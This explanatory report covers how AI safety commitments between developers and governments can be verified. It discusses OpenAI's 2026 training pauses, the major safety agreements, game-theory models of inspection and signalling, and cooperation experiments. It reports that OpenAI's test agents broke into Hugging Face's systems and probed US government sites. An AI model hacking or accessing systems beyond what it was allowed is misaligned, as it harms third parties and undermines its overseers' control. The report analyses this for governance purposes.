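# Verifying commitments in AI safety agreements between developers and governments

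## What it takes to show that a safety commitment is being kept

Companies that build advanced AI have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and, in some cases, stop work if the danger grows too great. Governments have made promises to the companies and to each other. Verification means finding out whether the parties keep these promises without relying on the word of whoever made them. Weapons inspectors and financial auditors have done this kind of work for decades. In AI it has barely begun, and most company promises can be checked only against the company's own account.

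### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI halted part of its training twice in 2026. In July, AI agents (models that act on computers without a person guiding each step) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause, already over, in reinforcement learning on its "latest models intended for deployment". Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September,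 added that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments. Neither OpenAI post gave the start and end dates of the two-week pause.

OpenAI announced another pause on Friday 25 September, saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). On 23 October it disclosed that training had restarted on 1 October (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). According to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the restart came 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have begun around 20 September. The public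 heard of the halt about five days late and of the restart about three weeks late. For most of October, anyone who relied on OpenAI's announcements had reason to think that its most advanced training was still paused. The delays need not mean bad faith, but they show that the announcements revealed little about whether training was running on any given day.

To confirm either pause independently, an outsider would have had to observe a good deal:

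- **All the chips OpenAI could use, rented as well as owned.** OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors on which AI models run) at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Watching that site alone would not exclude a run somewhere else.
- **What the chips were computing.** In reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, and serving customers requires the same computation. A data centre that draws full power may be doing either.
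- **Which model was in training.** The summer pause covered only some models and some runs.
- **The whole period, without gaps.** A visit on one day would not show what happened on the next.
- **The state of the new safeguards on the day of the restart**, because OpenAI had made the October restart depend on them.

Engineers have proposed ways to read some of these facts from chips and data centres, but neither OpenAI's posts nor the press reports on the pauses name anyone outside the company who confirmed that training had stopped. The US government knew of a related decision, the plan to delay Astra's release, because OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Two outside researchers, from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, were inside OpenAI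 from 21 July to 11 August, which probably overlapped with the summer pause. They were there to study the company's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, rather than to confirm a pause.

### Commitments, claims and evidence

A **commitment** is a stated promise to act, or not to act, in a certain way. OpenAI made one when it said it would resume only with additional safeguards. A **safety claim** is a statement, already true or false, about a model, a training run or a company's practice. An example from 18 August is "Our largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold." **Compliance** is conduct that matches the terms of a commitment, whether or not anybody sees it.

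**Credibility** is how much reason others have to believe that the promiser will keep a commitment. **Verification** is a process that gives one party evidence, independent of the other's word, that the other is following a rule. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define the verifiability of an agreement between states as the extent to which those states can determine whether the others are complying. They argue that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on its verifiability.

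A company can comply even if no one verifies it, and OpenAI may well have stopped exactly what it said it stopped. The cost of keeping a commitment can also make it more credible. OpenAI wrote that its tighter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that was only pretending would avoid such costs, so incurring them is some evidence of sincerity. But outsiders could not see how large the costs were. The experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which excludes any cost of the pause itself.

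### Public, hidden and conditional promises

How hard a promise is to check depends mostly on what outsiders can see when it is kept. Some promises have a public result. In its August post, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report on the Hugging Face incident within weeks, and anyone could see that it did so on 26 August. Whether the report was accurate is a separate safety claim that is much harder to test.

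Other promises concern conduct that outsiders cannot see. In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Outsiders may be unable to tell good protection from bad until somebody steals the weights, and perhaps not even then if the thief keeps the theft secret. Under the monitoring rules it described in August, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is mistaken. Only someone with access to the alerts and logs could tell whether they do.

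Conditional promises take effect only when something else happens, typically when a model crosses a danger threshold. Until then, a company that would break such a promise behaves the same as one that would keep it, so a company's clean record is weak evidence that it will keep the promise. Someone must also decide whether the condition has been met. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a high-level goal. On 7 August OpenAI judged that Astra might be at this level, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra was. In the post reporting this, it also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI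 had written the threshold, assessed the model against it and judged whether its own response was sufficient. These judgements may all have been correct, but a government that wanted to use them had to rely on the company for each one.

### Why honesty is hard to show

An honest company and a dishonest one have the same reasons to announce a pause. The announcement reassures regulators and customers, and the words are the same whether or not the chips stopped. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty exact:

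odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the company stopped ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

Suppose an observer thinks it 60% likely that a company has really stopped an activity it promised to stop (the numbers here are invented for illustration). If a company that had not stopped would be just as likely to announce that it had, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the announcement leaves the observer at 60%. If 95% of companies that stopped would pass an inspection, and 20% of those that did not, a pass multiplies the odds by 95/20, or 4.75, and raises the observer's estimate to about 88%. This inspection has a *detection probability* of 80%, the chance that it notices a violation, and a *false alarm* rate of 5%, the chance that an honest company fails it. An honest company gains from such a test because a dishonest one would often fail it.

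Real announcements are somewhat stronger evidence than the extreme case suggests, because a company that lies in public risks lawsuits and its employees may talk. Still, outsiders can seldom tell how much stronger. Days before OpenAI disclosed its summer pause, its rival Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Perhaps Anthropic's safeguards were better or OpenAI was stricter with itself, but the main evidence for each company's position was its own assessment.

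Better evidence exists, but the developer being assessed holds it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Such information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. When developers do give assessors more access, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, and they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

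Publishing everything would not be a sensible remedy. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and that outsiders would need experts to interpret them anyway. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents, while testing the company's defences, had found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. A full public account of that test before Brotli's maintainers released a fix would have proved OpenAI's diligence, but it would also have helped attackers exploit the flaw. This is the *transparency-security trade-off*: an inspection thorough enough to show compliance may also reveal secrets that harm the inspected party.

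If a promise is vague, even full access would not settle whether the company had kept it. No inspector could measure whether OpenAI was "confident", or say which safeguards would have counted as "additional". In August the company described the summer pause as covering its latest models intended for deployment, but by September it described the pause as covering "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". A reader cannot tell whether the two descriptions refer to the same runs.

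A developer that makes a safety commitment can usually change it. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reported in its August article on Astra's delay that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic did this openly and may have had good reasons, but anyone who had planned around the original commitment had no say in the change.

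Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they give and how little they rely on the company's word. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company.

### Who promises what to whom

Most of the promises are from developers to governments, and some give governments a little access. OpenAI has voluntary testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published by OpenAI, describes some of the results. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two new security flaws in it, which it combined into an attack that succeeded about half the time. This is real evidence about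 a product from people OpenAI does not employ, but it does not show whether a training run has stopped.

Developers also make promises that matter to other developers. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for weakening its pause commitment. Each company would find restraint easier if it could see that its rivals were restrained too, but companies are especially reluctant to show rivals their records.

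Governments also make promises to developers, but these attract less attention. A company that submits an unreleased model for official review needs to know that the agency will protect the model and that the terms will last. In the United States, the terms have not been stable. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, then signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

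States also make promises to each other. In September 2026 Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and to coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. He later told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The agreement is so loose that this statement doesn't contradict it, which is part of the problem with such promises. Harack and colleagues think states could verify much tighter ones, including rules on AI development in data centres, within a few years if they made a serious effort.

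### The main agreements

Four agreements contain most of what frontier developers (companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level) have promised to governments.

| Agreement | Parties | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies in July, eight more in September; the Biden administration | Voluntary, no penalty for breach | Companies arrange internal and external tests; no government inspector |
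| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, more later; the UK and South Korea as hosts | Voluntary | Each company publishes its own safety framework |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | Developers that choose to sign; the European Commission | Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the Code are law | Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines |
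| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | President Trump and the leaders of six companies | Voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator reports to a committee of the company's board |

In September 2023, Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five other companies joined the seven that had already made the White House's voluntary AI safety commitments. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted that they would face no punishment if they failed to follow through. The Seoul commitments added a conditional promise. Companies undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, which they would set themselves. The audits of the companies' conduct address how well they kept both sets of promises.

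The EU Code is the exception because a public authority with legal powers backs it. Developers can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has those duties, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

Trump and the six executives signed the newest of the four agreements on 29 September 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its second pause. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Its central clauses, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed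 by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces, commit each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
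2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

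The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord has no legal force for now, though its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing.

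The external auditor is an advance on the 2023 promise of outside testing, which concerned models more than the companies' own controls. But the clause has gaps that matter for verification. "As intended" presumably means as the company intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as designed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. The auditor's reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to the government whose president signed the document. No layer requires a company to stop or slow a training run, whatever the auditor finds.

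## What formal models say about cooperation that cannot be checked

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when an unchecked promise, such as those in the White House accord, is worth something, and how much checking it needs when it is not. The models are crude, the payoffs in the examples are only illustrative, and real people often act differently from the calculations. The models are useful for showing which quantities decide whether cooperation holds, and roughly how those quantities trade off.

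### Promises that cost nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

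Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the government considers every value equally likely. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the developer wants them 0.1 laxer. Precise reports cannot work, because if the government took them at face value, the developer would understate the danger. But the developer can credibly report whether the danger is below or above 0.7, and the government then sets the strictness at the midpoint of that range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both settings, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers below or above that point get the setting they prefer by telling the truth. If the developer wants rules laxer by 0.25 or more, even a coarse report like this is no longer credible, and the government learns nothing.

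Talk becomes less informative as interests diverge. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the whole truth can come out when both sides want the same thing, but when their interests are directly opposed, talking leaves them no better off than if the messages were noise. A developer that wants help against hackers who are after its model weights can probably just say so. But a safety commitment, like the announcement of a pause, carries no information if the developer gains from being believed whether or not it plans to comply.

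### How much detection cooperation needs

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly risk losing future cooperation as well as their reputations. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two parties choose whether to comply with an agreement or cheat. Each gets R if both comply and P if both cheat. A party that cheats while the other complies gets T, where T > R > P. If they played only once, both would cheat. In the repeated game, they can agree to comply until one of them detects a violation, and to cheat in every period after that.

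In textbook models of cooperation, each party immediately sees what the other did. But an AI company could skip its safety tests for months before a rival felt any effect, so let p be the probability of detecting a violation in each period. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. It is lower for parties that are impatient or doubt that the relationship will last.

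Cheating once gains T−R immediately. With probability p the other side finds out, and from the next period on the cheater gets P instead of R. Since d + d² + d³ and so on add up to d/(1−d), that loss is worth d(R−P)/(1−d) today. A party therefore does best to comply if

d·p·(R−P)/(1−d) ≥ T−R

Suppose that T=5, R=3 and P=1. If d is 0.9, the loss from being caught is worth 18 and the gain from cheating is 2, so the chance of detection in each period, p, must be at least 2/18, or 0.11. At this low rate, a party that cheated in every period would have about a 31% chance of going unnoticed for ten periods, but it still would not gain from cheating. If d is 0.6, the same loss is worth only 3, and p must be at least 0.67.

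If p is zero, the left side is zero, and no amount of patience makes up for it. The core of the case that unchecked cooperation fails is that a threat to stop cooperating doesn't deter cheating if the party making the threat can't tell when to carry it out. The argument depends on T being greater than R, so it applies only where a party can gain by cheating.

A known end date also undermines cooperation. In the last period, neither party has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Because both expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Companies that expect one of them to win the AI race soon are worryingly close to this case.

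### A prize too large to deter

If T rises to 25 and d stays at 0.9, cheating gains 22 and the loss is still worth 18, so p would have to be 1.22. No check can deter cheating, because even a cheater certain to be caught would gain more than it lost. More patient parties could still cooperate. At d=0.95 the loss is worth 38, and p=0.58 is enough.

A decisive lead in AI could resemble this case in the size of the prize, if it brings a lasting economic or military advantage. It could also weaken the punishment for cheating, because losing the other parties' cooperation matters little to a party that no longer needs them. In the formula, P rises towards R for the winner, so the left side shrinks towards zero, at which point patience no longer helps. Nobody knows whether AI will produce such a lead, but a party that expects one has the same reason to cheat whether or not it is right.

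The formula assumes that the cheater collects its gain before anyone can react. Suppose instead that with probability p a check catches the violation in time, so that the cheater gets P from the current period onwards and never receives T. The condition becomes

p·(R−P)/(1−d) ≥ (1−p)·(T−R)

With T=25 and d=0.9, this holds once p reaches 0.52. An early check that works about half the time therefore deters a violation that a later check would not, even if the later check were certain to detect it. This is a strong argument for monitoring the chips during a training run that takes months, rather than auditing the records afterwards.

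### False alarms and temporary punishment

Checks also go wrong in the other direction. Let q be the chance of a false alarm in a period when both parties complied, and let p now be the chance of an alarm when one of them cheated. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm only by p−q. The future that a cheater puts at risk is also worth less than before, because a false alarm may end it anyway. The condition becomes

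d·(p−q)·(R−P)/(1−d(1−q)) ≥ T−R

With the first set of payoffs, d=0.9 and q=0.05, p must now reach 0.21 instead of 0.11. The greater harm is to honest parties. Even if neither party ever cheats, cooperation ends after 20 periods on average, which is less than two years with monthly checks. The value of the agreement to each of them, compared with never cooperating, falls from 20 to about 13.8.

Punishment need not be permanent, though. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. The price drops when a member secretly overproduces, but it also drops when demand is weak. Whenever it falls below an agreed trigger price, all the members go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so the members know that weak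 demand caused the low price. They still have to carry out the punishment, because otherwise overproducing would become profitable. In one example, with a 2.5% chance of a trigger each week, the cartel has a ten-week price war about once a year. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

The same idea works in the example above. If an alarm suspends cooperation for five periods instead of ending it, honest parties cooperate four-fifths of the time, and the agreement is worth about 16.9 to each of them rather than 13.8. But the milder punishment is a weaker threat, so detection must improve, with p rising from 0.21 to about 0.37.

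Confirming an alarm before acting on it helps more. Suppose a company is punished only if it fails two independent inspections of the kind described earlier, each of which catches 80% of violations and wrongly fails 5% of honest companies. The probability of detecting a violation drops to 64%, still far above what deterrence requires here, while false alarms drop to 0.25%, or one in every 400 periods. This result depends heavily on the inspections being independent, since two inspectors who read the same misleading log will make the same mistake.

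The cartel in Green and Porter's model also relies on a signal that every member sees. Without one, the members could not agree on when to start or stop punishing. The accord allows an auditor's report to go only to the company's own board, which gives the other parties nothing to respond to.

### How often to inspect

An *inspection game* involves an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee that has a reason to break the rules. According to von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. In the simplest version, an undetected violation gains the inspectee g, a detected one costs it b, and complying brings zero. If the inspector comes with probability x and always catches a violation, cheating is worth (1−x)g − xb on average. That is zero or less when

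x ≥ g/(g+b)

If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating (b=9g), inspecting 10% of the time is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss (g=9b), inspections are needed 90% of the time. If each inspection catches only 80% of violations, the first figure rises to 12.5% and the second to more than 100%, so in the second case even constant inspection would not deter cheating.

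Within limits, penalties can therefore replace inspections. The EU can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, which increases b. The White House accord names no penalty, so b consists of the embarrassment and lost business that the company would suffer only if someone outside it learned of the violation.

Inspections that deter all cheating find nothing, so an inspector who has to pay for them is tempted to stop. Once the inspectee expects that, it starts to cheat. A binding, public schedule of random inspections solves this problem because the inspector can no longer save money by skipping them. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this inspector leadership in *Inspection games*.

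Violations are harder to deter when the inspectee can count the inspections. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. In the smallest case, with one inspection for two periods, and if b=9g, the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/11 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. If the inspector commits to this plan, the inspectee complies until the inspection has been used. After that nothing deters the inspectee, so a violation occurs with probability 1/11. If g=9b, that probability is 9/19, or nearly half. An outside evaluator's visit to a company has the same weakness if everyone knows the date it ends.

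### Paying to be believed

A party that cannot be inspected can still try to give others reason to believe it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to do this. Leaders *sink costs* when they pay up front for something, such as mobilising troops, whatever happens later. They *tie their hands* when they ensure that they will suffer if they don't follow through, for instance by making a promise so publicly that voters would punish them for breaking it. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff.

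A costly signal works only if sending it would cost an insincere party more than it would gain. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to any developer. A pause costs 4 to a developer that had good reasons to stop anyway and 12 to one that is racing. Only the first will pause, so pausing distinguishes the two. If trust becomes worth 15, perhaps because a large government contract depends on it, both will pause, and pausing no longer distinguishes them. To judge OpenAI's costly security measures as a signal, outsiders would therefore need to know what the company stood to gain from them as well as what they cost.

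Sunk costs are also stronger evidence about the present than about the future. Once the money is spent, it is gone whether or not the company keeps its promise, so the temptation to break the promise remains. Tying hands does bear on the future, but the expected penalty for breaking a promise is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone notices. If that chance is zero, so is the expected penalty, which means this kind of signal depends on verification and cannot replace it. It also depends on the audience continuing to hold the company to its original promise. When Anthropic openly revised its commitment to pause, it could argue that it had changed a promise rather than broken one.

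Fearon's result that nobody bluffs can fail when a signal has more than one effect. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops both costs money and raises the chance of winning a war. In his model, which includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A training pause may have similarly mixed effects, since a company can use the time to fix its infrastructure and come out stronger. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to international bodies, which might influence states by binding them or by giving them a costly way to signal their intentions.

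### When silence counts against a party

A government does not need to force a party to reveal information if the party can withhold it but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with the line of theory Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981 on this setting.

Suppose five developers have safeguards that deserve scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all stay silent, the government assumes each has the average score, 60, so the developer with 100 does better by publishing. That lowers the average among the silent developers to 50, so the developer with 80 publishes too. The average then drops to 40, so the developer with 60 publishes, and then to 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and the government can infer its score from its silence.

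Without proof, the result disappears, because all five claim 100 and the government is back at 60. Silence counts against a party only where honest parties could have proved their claims. This is perhaps the best argument for building verification tools even if nobody has to use them, because refusing to take a test is evidence only when a good test exists.

The result depends on how much a developer loses by disclosing. If proving a score exposes secrets worth 25 points to the developer, those with scores of 100 and 80 still publish. The one with 60 does not, because its score is only 20 points above the average of those that stay silent. Three developers now stay silent, one of them with fairly good safeguards, and the government cannot tell them apart. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore inconveniences honest companies and also helps the worst ones hide their poor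 safeguards.

The government must also know that the developer has the information. A company that has never tested its model for some danger has nothing to disclose, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is hiding something. Even true disclosures need a sceptical reader, because the developer chooses what to disclose. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who picks a chart, perhaps an accurate one, on which one furnace comes out cheaper over its lifetime.

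### Races in which information raises the danger

All this suggests that parties do better when they know more about each other, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a rival's success is worth 1−e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

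For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Risk is lowest in every case when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if the others are also weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often. Knowing every team's capability is therefore more dangerous than knowing only one's own, although the reverse can be true at lower enmity, as in the bottom row.

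Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the result depends on how much a small lead matters. Armstrong and colleagues let the team with the higher score win for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

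where e is here the mathematical constant and m measures *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and over 99% when m is 50. For the high level of enmity that they simulate, public information is the more dangerous kind only when m is above about 6. Below that, it is safer than private information, because states that learn they are far behind stop gambling.

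Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as a historical example. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and in 1957 Khrushchev claimed that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its true capabilities. The episode fits the theory of cheap talk only loosely, since the Americans believed a boast they had reason to doubt, but it shows that an uncheckable claim can harm the side that makes it.

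These models count against verification less than they first appear to. The information in them is about how strong each team is, whereas verifying a safety commitment means checking whether a team is taking the precautions it promised. Neither model includes an agreement that the teams could enforce. Armstrong and colleagues say that agreements might let teams escape the race to the bottom, and note in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because states can then make their own behaviour depend on that of others.

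Their equations can be used to work out the effect of an agreement in a fully decisive race with public information, enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 between the two states. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The expected payoff is 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the laggard. If both promised full safety and kept their word, the leader would get 1 and the laggard 0.5. But the laggard could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.9, win the race and expect a payoff of nearly 0.9. The leader knows this, so a promise that it cannot check will not hold.

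No one can threaten to punish the laggard later either, because the race happens only once, so cheating has to be detected before the race ends. If being caught in time only sends both states back to the unsafe race, the laggard will comply as long as the chance of being caught is at least one half. Moderately reliable checks are again enough if they come early.

An inspector who counts a company's chips to confirm a pause also learns how strong the company is. In a close and decisive race, that knowledge could make things worse, which is a reason to prefer checks that reveal little beyond whether the company is complying.

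### Agreements that hold without checks

Some agreements need no inspector because nobody wants to break them. If T is smaller than R, the condition for compliance holds even when p is zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention biological weapons, which have a relatively high chance of infecting the side that uses them. Some writers use this to explain why states have used them so rarely, even though the treaty against them has weak provisions. They also argue that most states have little reason to race for nuclear weapons because they are publicly known to be far behind the leaders, although these states also receive technology in return for restraint.

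*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it in exchange. The bargain can enforce itself because each side would lose by walking away. When the rewards of getting ahead are high, however, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals lies within a certain range. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, finds that even without a bargain, a moderately hostile or weak laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

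Some AI commitments may be of this kind. A developer has its own reasons to stop its agents from breaking into other companies, and two governments that fear the same accident may both gain from an honest warning. Using scarce inspectors to check promises like these would be a mistake.

Still, each side has to believe that the other also prefers mutual compliance. Suppose each party gets 3 if both comply, 1 if neither does, 2 if it cheats while the other complies, and 0 if it complies alone. Complying is then the best response to a party that complies, but a party unsure of the other does best to comply only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If complying alone gives −7 instead, because the other side gains a permanent lead, the required confidence rises to 89%. Talk may not provide that confidence, because even a party that plans to cheat wants the other to comply. Inspections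 might, although in this case they would reassure two parties that were already willing to comply.

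## What controlled experiments found about monitoring and honest auditing

The conditions in the previous section assume that parties calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. In two laboratory experiments, volunteers played nearly the same repeated game with information that was sometimes wrong. They cooperated less when errors were frequent, but they didn't stop, even in a game where the theory predicted they would. A third experiment, among several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, tested whether auditors report more honestly when the factory no longer chooses and pays them.

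### Games in which moves misfire

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 volunteers play a game in anonymous pairs on computers at a Harvard laboratory. In each round, a player could cooperate, losing 2 points to give the partner a larger benefit, or defect, which changed neither player's score. After every round the pair had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so pairings lasted about eight rounds on average. Each player then got a new partner.

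The computer sometimes switched a player's move to its opposite. Players knew when their own move had been switched but not when their partner's had, so they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate or accidental. The cooperation rates below come from the last four pairings of each session, when players had had some time to learn.

| Benefit to the partner (cost: 2) | Moves that misfire | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
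|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 54% | 32% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 75% | 49% |
| 5 | 1 in 8 | 79% | 61% |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 1 in 16 | 87% | 82% |
| 8 | none | 83% | 78% |

The theory rules out cooperation between self-interested players only in the game with a benefit of 3. If two players cooperate until either defects, and then both defect for good, a player who cheats when there are no errors gains 2 points and loses future cooperation worth 7. When errors change one move in eight, the gain is 1.5 points and the expected loss is only about 1.3, partly because an error would soon have ended the cooperation anyway. People cooperated least in this game, as the theory predicts, but they still cooperated about a third of the time.

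The games with a benefit of 8 show the effect of errors alone. Cooperation was 78% when no moves misfired and 82% when one in 16 did, a difference that could easily be chance. More frequent errors did reduce cooperation, which fell to 59% when one move in eight misfired.

Players coped with errors by becoming slower to punish. When a partner who had always cooperated defected for the first time, 77% of players kept cooperating in the game where one move in 16 misfired, compared with 42% in the game without errors. Many told the experimenters that they had assumed the first defection was an error. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that in the game with one error in 16, 42% of players waited for three defections in a row before responding and another 24% waited for two.

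This patience raised expected earnings. When the benefit was 8 and one move in eight misfired, a player who waited for two defections could expect to earn 29.7 points per pairing, compared with 24.0 for one who permanently gave up on a partner after one defection and 21.0 for one who always defected. Yet an estimated 23% of players in that game always defected. Some of them almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more.

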